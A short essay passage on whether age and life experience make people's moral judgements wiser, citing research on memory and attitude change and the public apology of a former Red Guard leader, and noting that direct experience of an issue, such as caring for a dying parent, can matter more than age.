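Older people have experienced both youth and old age. A 70-year-old may have brought up children, nursed a dying parent and watched several confident moral movements come and go. Kiley and Vaisey suggested that people may not form a clear view on some subjects, such as the care of ageing parents, until they have to face them. Experience can also show people that they did wrong. Song Binbin, a student leader at a Beijing school where Red Guards beat a vice-principal to death in 1966, publicly apologised in 2014, when she was in her sixties.

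Two things may weaken this advantage. People must compare their views at 20 and 70 from memory, and Protzko and Schooler's results suggest that adults partly reconstruct their youth from what they are like now. Age can also make judgement worse. Some psychologists think normal changes in the ageing brain can increase prejudice, so attitudes people acquire late in life aren't necessarily wiser.

Age is also only a rough guide to who has experience of a particular issue. A developer deciding how a chatbot should talk to someone whose father wants help to die could ask people who have been in that situation. A 30-year-old who has cared for a dying parent may know more about the question than a 70-year-old who hasn't.
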